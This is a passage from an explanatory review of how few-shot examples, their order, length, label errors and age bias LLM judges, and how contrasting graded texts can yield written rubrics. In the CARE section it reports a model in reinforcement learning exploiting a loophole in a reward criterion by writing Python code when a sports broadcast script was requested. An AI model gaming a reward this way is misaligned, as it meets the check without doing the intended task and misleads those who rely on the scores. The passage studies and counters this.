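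### Too many passing examples

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described two biases in GPT-3. The model favored labels that appeared often among its examples (majority-label bias) and labels that appeared near the end of the prompt (recency bias). Recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias. When the examples were three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half were.

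Majority-label bias can also affect judges. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about short videos matched the correct answers. Each prompt contained four examples with verdicts, and the answers to be judged stayed the same. Two people also judged the answers, and a language model settled their disagreements. The table shows the results for 200 answers, 56.5% of which the people accepted.

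| Verdicts in the examples | Judge accepts | Wrong accepts | Wrong rejects | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% |

With three accepted examples, the judge accepted far too many answers. A developer who looked only at overall agreement would have missed this, because the agreement rate of 63.5% lies between the results for the two balanced sets. Comparing the judge's acceptance rate with people's reveals the problem. On a second dataset, the same examples raised the judge's acceptance rate to 83.0%, while people accepted 63.5% of answers.

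Three rejected examples had no comparable effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the accepted examples strengthened the judge's existing tendency to accept. They tested only one accept-heavy set, which also had a different mix of question types, but a further test with single examples pointed in the same direction. Developers who collect mostly good work as examples could easily end up with an accept-heavy set.

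In other tasks the effect is more gradual. *BiasICL* (2025) found that image-reading models called skin lesions malignant more often as the share of malignant examples rose, and the increase was nearly linear. The *Salamandra Technical Report* found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions relied less on the most common label. The strongest current judges may therefore be less affected, but none of these experiments tested them.

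The closest evidence on recent models concerns a judge's own earlier verdicts. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, yes-or-no questions such as whether some code was ready for use. The models answered each question on its own or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. This history changed the most common verdict in 15% of comparisons, though some of those changes were probably due to chance. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as 50, and the effect was roughly twice as large on questions the model had answered inconsistently.

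Temkit is evidence that earlier verdicts influence a judge's later ones, but the direction of the effect is unclear. The paper reports that even a balanced history pushed models toward "no", yet its own formula gives a shift toward "yes" for the same numbers. Judging each item in a new conversation avoids the effect.

### Balancing and calibration

The simplest remedy is to show the judge equal numbers of passing and failing examples. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of people's with every balanced set. But balancing didn't make individual verdicts reliable. Agreement was only 59.0% for one balanced set.

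A developer could state the expected pass rate in the prompt to keep a balanced set of examples from making failure look too common, but this can lower accuracy. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested the idea on models that sort texts into categories. Giving one of them, Jev, the true frequency of each category raised its accuracy by 1.9 points in one test and lowered it by 0.4 in another. On consumer complaints, Jev was 11.5 points less accurate with the previous year's frequencies than with the true ones. Frequencies estimated from 100 recent labeled texts worked about as well as the true ones.

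Calibration instead corrects the verdict after the model produces it. In the 2021 study, Zhao and colleagues replaced the text to be classified with "N/A". With one positive and one negative example in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, although "N/A" is neither. To remove this bias, calibration divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A", then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a real review gets 60% for positive and 40% for negative, the corrected figures are about 48% and 52%, which changes the verdict from positive to negative.

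This method doesn't apply directly to grading, because a blank exam answer deserves a 0 and a good judge shouldn't be undecided about it. The developer instead needs a sample of answers with known grades to measure how far the judge's pass rate is off and adjust the cutoff. The method also requires the probabilities behind the verdict, which some services don't provide.

### Order and the luck of the draw

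Most of the evidence on how the order of examples affects grading comes from older models. In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) had three versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grade 72 essays by English learners. The prompts contained up to three examples, with high, medium and low scores in every possible order.

With the same mix of scores in the prompt, ending on a high-scored example instead of a low-scored one raised the scores GPT-3.5 gave by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on the five-point scale, based on a conversion of Yoshida's regression results. For GPT-4, the difference was at most about 0.06 points. The order of the examples mattered more than the number at each score.

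A developer can check whether example order affects a newer judge by reversing the examples and scoring the same answers again. Shuffling the order for every item prevents a consistent bias toward one score, but it adds noise because two equally good answers may be scored with different orders. Scoring each item once in each order and averaging the results is fairer. With a fixed pair of examples, this requires only two versions of the prompt, and the service can cache both.

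The choice of examples can matter even more. When Ahmad and colleagues used a single example in their prompts, the acceptance rate on one dataset ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five random draws of that example. The model that wrote the answers saw the same example, so some of this spread may come from differences in the answers. The researchers recommend reporting the average and spread over at least four draws.

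In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025), each prompt shows one example article at each of four quality levels, and each run uses a new combination. Averaging several runs reduces the influence of any one article. But each level has at most two articles, so a badly chosen one would still appear in about half the runs.

### When length stands in for quality

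If every good example is long and every bad one is short, a judge could learn to favor long answers. The invented examples below show how matching the lengths removes this cue.

| Set | Strong examples | Weak examples | Examples that fit "over 130 words is strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 190 and 210 words | 60 and 80 words | 4 of 4 |
| Matched | 80 and 200 words | 75 and 205 words | 2 of 4 |

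In the unmatched set, length explains the scores as well as quality does, so the judge might fail a complete 70-word answer and pass a 220-word answer full of padding. In the matched set, each strong example has a weak partner of almost the same length. No length cutoff fits all four scores, so the judge has to look for another difference.

Language models learn this kind of shortcut. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, gave five small models 16 examples of two categories, choosing the longest texts from one category and the shortest from the other. The models were then less accurate on new texts whose length didn't match the examples of their category. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words was enough to cause this.

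The length bias generally appeared at around eight examples and grew stronger with more, so a single pair may not be enough to cause it. But these were classification tasks, and a judge that already favors long answers may need fewer examples. Schoch and Ji also found that examples with the opposite pattern could counter a length bias they had trained into Llama 3 8B.

Pairs of good and bad examples matched for length may not be typical of what students write, because good answers are often longer and explain more. A developer can test whether matching is necessary by adding sentences with no content to some answers. If their scores rise more with the examples in the prompt than with the rubric alone, the examples have probably led the judge to favor longer answers. The same test works for headings, bullet points or technical vocabulary.

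### Wrong grades in the pool

Bodner's study gives detailed evidence on wrong labels, although its models sort texts such as legal clauses and customer requests instead of grading them. For each new text, the program retrieved the most similar labeled texts as examples. Correctly labeled examples raised the accuracy of one model, Jev, by 7.7 points. Bodner then gave 30% of the pool wrong labels. Random wrong labels lowered Jev's accuracy by 3.9 points, and wrong labels from similar categories lowered it by 7.0, which left Jev hardly more accurate than without examples. Wrong labels from similar categories lowered the accuracy of six other models by 12.6 points on average, and four of them did worse than with no examples.

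Wrong labels did more damage when they matched. In a separate test, Bodner used texts whose prompts contained three correctly labeled examples and changed some of those labels. Changing them all to the same wrong category lowered the score by 13.2 points more than using different wrong categories. Deleting the examples lowered it by 13.1 points less than mislabeling them, so a developer should drop an example if a person doubts its label.

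Grading is likely to produce the more harmful kinds of error. A teacher rarely gives a 0 to an answer worth 2, but may well give it a 1, and a lenient teacher's wrong grades are all too high. But a judge with a clear rubric may notice that an example's grade is wrong. Bodner's experiments don't show how much a rubric protects against such errors.

Checking part of a large pool helps only a little. Rechecking a random 10% of Bodner's pool recovered 0.7 of the 7.0 points lost, about what would be expected from finding a tenth of the errors. Checking the 10% that the program retrieved most often recovered 1.0. Automatically dropping examples whose labels the model disputed didn't help. A fixed set of four examples is much easier to keep accurate, because two people can check every grade in a few minutes.

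### Disputed grades and warnings

Some grades are disputed rather than wrong. For these, the prompt could list every grader's score and reasons, much as Tamber and colleagues showed several people's notes on each email. They didn't compare this with showing one person's notes, so we don't know whether the extra notes help. To mark the boundary between two grades, it seems safer to use an example whose grade the graders agree on.

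Developers can also tell the judge to treat the labels as guidance. Tamber and colleagues did so, but their judges seemed to follow the annotators closely anyway. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a stronger warning, which told the judge to disregard prior scores and other information about earlier attempts. On a summarization task, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking the judge to analyze each criterion step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points.

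The warning worked better for categories. GPT-4.1 checked whether 219 commercial messages complied with a company's rules. Adding a wrong earlier label to the prompt lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. This result comes from one model on one task. A judge that ignored all labels would gain nothing from good examples, so developers need a warning that makes it ignore only the bad ones. Testing a warning on a few deliberately mislabeled examples would show whether it does.

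### Pools that go out of date

A pool of graded replies can become outdated as the models being judged improve. If every new reply is better than the best example, the judge may give them all top marks. The weak examples may also show mistakes that newer models no longer make.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, studied a related problem in judges trained to choose the correct one of two mathematical solutions. They trained the judges on solutions by older models, which solved about 25% of the problems on the first attempt, then tested them on solutions by newer models, which solved about 45%. Accuracy fell for every combination of three base models and three training methods. It may have fallen partly because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But outdated training data probably also played a part, because retraining on the newer solutions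 improved accuracy in every case, though only very slightly for one training method.

This evidence applies only indirectly to examples in a prompt, because training may tie a judge closely to one kind of solution, while a few examples leave its general abilities intact.

Bodner's tests on consumer complaints are more relevant here because the examples were in the prompt. Retrieving complaints from 2023 raised accuracy on those from 2024 by 2.6 points, but retrieving complaints from 2025 raised accuracy on those from 2026 by only 0.05 points. The small gain may be due to the complaints' length rather than their age, since examples also helped little with long texts in other tests.

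A developer can check whether a pool has aged by regularly having people grade a few dozen recent texts, then having the judge score the same texts with and without the examples. A growing share of top marks is an early sign of aging. When the examples stop helping, the developer should add newly graded texts to the pool. Singh and colleagues found that training on older and then newer solutions gave more balanced results than training on either alone, which is a reason to keep some old examples if older kinds of text still turn up.

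### When nothing in the pool is similar

Retrieval returns the nearest example even when it has little to do with the text being judged. The program can set a minimum similarity and use the rubric alone when no example reaches it. Suppose examples raise accuracy on validation data from 78% to 86% when the nearest one has a similarity above 0.8, but lower it from 75% to 68% when the similarity is below 0.6. The program should then use only the rubric when the nearest example is below 0.6. Setting a minimum seems sensible, but none of the studies here tested it with judges.

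The rubric has to be good enough to work alone. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) compared prompts that contained a rubric, graded examples or both in a bioinformatics course. Examples alone were enough for simple questions, but harder questions needed the rubric.

Falling back to the rubric alone can also be unfair. Answers with no close match are often unusual ones, and they would be graded with a different prompt from everyone else's. If the examples make the judge stricter, unusual answers get easier marking. The developer can measure this difference by scoring one set of answers with both prompts. Another option is to fall back to a fixed set of examples that covers the scale, so the judge at least has graded examples for every answer.

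## Can the contrast be turned into written criteria instead?

A developer can compare a strong text with a weak one, write down how they differ, and give the judge those criteria instead of the texts. Criteria made this way have improved judges' accuracy in several experiments. But a few studies have compared giving models individual cases with giving them a written summary of the same material, and the cases mostly worked better. None of these studies tested a judge grading work by a rubric.

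### From one pair to two criteria

In the pair about sweating, "Sweat evaporates, and the water takes heat away from the skin" earned 2 points and "The sweat dries off your skin, so you cool down" earned 1. Both answers describe evaporation, but only the first explains where the heat goes. This suggests two criteria, worth one point each:

1. The answer says that sweat evaporates or dries.
2. The answer says that this takes heat away from the skin.

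"Sweat evaporates from your skin, and that makes you cooler" meets only the first criterion and gets a 1, the same score it should get when the judge is given the examples. "Sweat is cold, so it cools your skin" meets neither and gets a 0. The pair of examples alone doesn't determine the second score. Whoever wrote the criteria assumed that evaporation earned the first point, and the teacher should confirm this.

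The wording of the criteria also matters. If the second criterion only required the answer to mention heat, "Sweat evaporates and gives heat to your skin" would get full marks despite reversing the direction of heat transfer. If the first required the word "evaporates", which only the stronger answer uses, a correct answer in plainer words would lose marks. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns similarly that criteria drawn from preferred and rejected answers can inherit artifacts from those preferences.

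### New criteria for every pair

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, automate the process for pairs of chatbot replies. They start with pairs for which the preferred reply is known:

1. A large model, Qwen3-235B, chooses the qualities that matter for the request, such as logical consistency, and assesses each reply on them. It has to quote the parts of the request and the reply that support each point.
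2. The model uses both assessments to write a short list of criteria that explains the preference.
3. The model judges the pair again by those criteria. If it doesn't choose the preferred reply, the program discards them.

A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then learns from 3,000 pairs to write such criteria. For each new pair, it reads the request and both replies and writes a separate list for that pair, which the judge uses to choose between the replies.

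One request was for an executive summary of a marketing agency's website. The first reply was a short paragraph, and the second was a long, heavily formatted report that broke off mid-sentence. Without criteria, Qwen3-8B chose the report because it was "comprehensive". It chose the paragraph when given generated criteria that required a complete summary and ruled out unrequested headings and bullet points.

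The table shows the accuracy of the same untrained judge, in percent, on three benchmarks of preferred and rejected replies.

| Criteria given to Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Written in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Written after contrasting the replies | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

The large model supplied the training material for both kinds of criteria, so most of the 6.8-point difference between them probably comes from analyzing the replies first. For example, on a question about whether JavaScript is a front-end or back-end language, the one-step criteria required three correct facts. Both replies contained them, so the judge defaulted to the longer reply, even though it was cut off. The contrast-based criteria helped by requiring a finished answer.

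The judge can still misapply good criteria. In the same example, it also faulted the longer reply for having no conclusion, although that reply contains a sentence beginning "In summary".

Some of the gain may come from making the model reason before it chooses. In Jayarao and colleagues' study, turning on reasoning improved a Qwen 3 model's performance on RewardBench about as much as the contrast-based criteria did here, though that model was half the size. Testing both on the same model would show whether the criteria add anything to ordinary reasoning.

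### Criteria for training a model

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use contrast to write criteria for training a model, not for scoring finished work. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each prompt and becomes more likely to write responses like those with high rewards. The reward is the share of criteria a response meets:

r = (criteria met) / (all criteria)

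Models learn to exploit loopholes in written criteria. In one case, the prompt was for a sports broadcast script, but the criterion only required a script, so the model wrote Python code.

At each training step, CARE has a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compare the highest-reward response with a good response that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the judge finds a loophole, it rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. In this case, it added that the script must be for a sports broadcast and not a program. Breaking a prohibition reduces the reward to zero, so a response that meets nine of ten criteria gets 0 instead of 0.9 if the tenth is a prohibition.

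If the judge finds no loophole, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two responses and turns it into a new or stricter criterion. For a question about music and plant growth, the judge tightened a requirement for "specific studies" to at least two named studies or experiments.

The next table shows how well Qwen2.5-7B-Base did after different kinds of training. Arena-Hard 2.0 tests models on difficult chat prompts, and InfoBench tests how well they follow detailed instructions.

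| Training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 74.8 |
| Imitating GPT-4.1's responses | 1.3 | 82.2 |
| Fixed criteria | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Criteria from comparing the model's own responses | 3.2 | 79.0 |
| CARE, closing loopholes only | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| The same, without GPT-4.1's response | 4.4 | 77.4 |
| CARE, sharpening criteria only | 9.3 | 81.1 |
| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 |

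The fourth row uses the method from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), which compares responses from the current model with those from a reference version. CARE did better, probably in part because it compares responses with a text that two other models had checked for quality. Directly imitating GPT-4.1's responses helped much less on Arena-Hard.

These scores measure the trained model, so they are weak evidence of how accurately a judge would grade with the criteria. In a separate, more relevant check, people agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about loopholes when the judge could see GPT-4.1's response, but with only 67.1% when it couldn't. Having a good response to compare against evidently helped the judge recognize a bad response that technically met the criteria.

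### Borrowing rubrics from similar questions

Retrieval can also help a model write criteria. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) retrieves the rubrics of similar questions and has a model use them to write a rubric for a new question. The questions come from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Each criterion adds points for something a good answer does or subtracts points for a fault.

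Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics for 300 questions, and a small judge used them to score physicians' answers. The researchers correlated these scores with the scores the same judge gave using the physicians' rubrics. They also measured how many words the two sets of rubrics shared.

| How Qwen3-14B wrote the rubrics | Shared wording | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.231 | 0.426 |
| 20 random rubrics | 0.293 | 0.466 |
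| 20 rubrics of similar questions | 0.304 | 0.495 |
| The same, with reasoning off | 0.331 | 0.545 |
| After fine-tuning on physicians' rubrics | 0.311 | 0.457 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.311 | 0.331 |

The paper emphasizes the best result, 0.545, but the model wrote those rubrics with reasoning off, while the version with random rubrics had reasoning on. With reasoning on in both, similar rubrics beat random ones by only 0.03, a difference that could easily be chance with 300 questions.

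Rubrics that resembled the physicians' more closely didn't always produce better scores. The model trained by reinforcement learning beat the version with random rubrics on every measure of similarity, including a language model's ratings of meaning, but its rubrics led to the worst scores.

The model probably learned from the examples, among other things, how to use negative points. Under the rubrics it wrote without examples, answers scored −0.035 on average, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics. One published rubric written without examples shows a likely reason. It has five positive criteria worth 17 points in total and five negative ones worth −17, but the negative ones describe good behavior, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". An answer that did everything right would therefore score 0. With retrieved examples, the model made this mistake in only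 one of the five negative criteria it wrote for the same question.

Retrieval also made the rubrics more repetitive. They sometimes had one criterion that rewarded recommending a transfer to a better-equipped hospital and another that penalized not recommending it, which counts the same point twice.

### Principles a judge collects as it works

Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, had GPT-4.1 collect general principles while judging which of two replies to a question about an image was better. The program stores the principles in a prompt that the judge uses to write specific instructions for each new pair. After judging, the model criticizes its own work, and it revises the stored principles after every four pairs. One revision instructed the judge to look for both overstatements and omissions and to weigh how much each matters.

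In the selective version, the judge first compares every pair in both orders with a plain prompt. Only pairs whose verdict depends on the order go through the longer process and contribute to the principles. The table shows the percentage of pairs each method judged correctly in both orders, and its cost as a multiple of the plain prompt's.

| Method | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Cost |
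|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 52.9 | 74.7 | 1.0 |
| Majority of five plain runs | 53.7 | 76.9 | 5.0 |
| New instructions for each pair, no collected principles | 52.9 | 74.2 | 2.5 |
| Similar past cases and notes | 62.9 | 76.4 | 12.9 |
| Principles, updated on all pairs | 64.6 | 72.7 | 10.9 |
| Principles, updated on order-dependent pairs | 64.8 | 80.8 | 3.9 |

The selective version also raised the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders, from 80.1% to 94.0% on the first benchmark and from 86.3% to 94.7% on the second. Consistency couldn't fall, because the program keeps every verdict that was already consistent. But most of the newly consistent verdicts were correct, about 86% on the first benchmark and 73% on the second.

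The method can't correct a judge that is consistently wrong. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong verdict in both orders on 340 of 1,247 pairs, and the selective version never rechecks these pairs. Human-labeled examples could reveal such errors, but the principles here come only from the judge's self-criticism.

### The same cases as texts and as summaries

No published experiment seems to compare how well a judge scores when given graded pairs as texts and when given the same pairs as written criteria. The closest test is in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), which had Llama judges predict which of two chatbot replies a particular user would prefer. The prompt included some of the user's earlier choices, a written description of the user based on such choices, both, or neither.

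| Judge and source of the choices | Neither | Earlier choices | Description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Chatbot Arena | 53.7% | 55.1% | 57.4% | 57.9% |
| Llama 70B, Chatbot Arena | 56.7% | 62.0% | 53.7% | 62.0% |
| Llama 8B, PRISM | 52.8% | 54.9% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| Llama 70B, PRISM | 54.4% | 57.8% | 53.8% | 57.0% |

The margins of error are about four points for Chatbot Arena and 1.25 for PRISM, so the clearest result is the last row, where the earlier choices helped and the description didn't. The description may have been a poor summary. When the 8B model wrote its descriptions with a prompt that a larger model had helped optimize, its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 57.4% to 59.2%. A description of a person also differs from a rubric, and someone's taste may be harder to write down than what a complete science answer contains.

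Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*, found a similar pattern in other tasks, such as checking medical statements and predicting which films a person had watched. A model wrote a critique of its answer to each labeled case. Later prompts contained either the five most similar cases with their critiques or one summary of all the critiques. With OpenAI models, the retrieved cases did better in 12 of 14 comparisons, by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-4o-mini and 8.6 for o4-mini. But when Llama 4 Scout used critiques written by o4-mini, the summary did better in all seven.

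*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that AI agents, too, mostly did no better with lessons drawn from past work than with the records of that work. It recommends testing any such summary against the material it came from.

Evidence from grading points the other way, but the comparison is less fair. *HypoEval* (Li, Li and Tan, 2025) derived criteria from 30 human-scored texts and from research on evaluation. It kept the five whose scores best matched the human scores on those texts, had the judge score each new text on all five, and averaged the results. For the coherence of summaries, the rank correlation between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human scores was 0.58 with the criteria, 0.37 with scored examples and 0.50 with neither. For factual consistency, however, Llama 3.3 70B did better with examples than with the criteria (0.61 versus 0.49). The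 comparison favored the criteria because they also drew on research and their five scores were averaged.

### Choosing between criteria and texts

Criteria are much shorter than examples, but using them saves little money if the examples are fixed and cached. Criteria save more when they replace retrieved pairs, but most of that saving disappears if a model writes new criteria for each item, as in CDRRM, because the extra call costs about as much as a retrieved pair.

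A stronger reason to use criteria is that people can inspect them. A teacher who reads "no headings or bullet points" can delete the rule if she doesn't mind headings. If she sees only two graded texts, she can't tell whether the judge has inferred that rule. Fixed criteria also hold every student to the same written standard. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turns a rubric into a checklist once and reuses it unchanged, and the judge cites evidence from the text for its decisions. The system's scores changed less than those of other methods when the researchers reworded the original rubric.

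On student essays, GPT-4o's weighted kappa with people was 0.71 with this system and 0.44 when it scored directly from the rubric. But the system, unlike the direct method, had also adjusted its scores using 200 essays graded by people. The main comparison didn't test the alternative of using those essays as a pool of examples.

Examples are more useful when people recognize good work but can't easily explain it, as with the tone of a letter. They can also clear up ambiguities that nobody foresaw. For instance, a sample sports commentary would have shown what "script" meant to a model that might otherwise write Python.

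Developers can use both written criteria and retrieved examples. Databricks' *MemAlign*, a tool for adapting judges to experts' feedback, stores general guidelines and retrieves specific examples for difficult cases. In the company's test on one criterion, removing either made the judge worse. Another approach, used in GUIDE, is to attach contrastive rationales to the examples, so that the texts come with written reasons.

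A developer could start with criteria, since one added sentence helped GPT-5.4 more than any example did. The judge could then use the criteria to score the pairs they came from. If its scores match the experts' grades, the criteria probably capture the difference. If it gives both texts in a pair the same score, the criteria have missed something, and that pair may be worth keeping in the prompt as an example. The developer should then test the criteria on other graded texts, because they can fit the original pairs and still fail on new ones.
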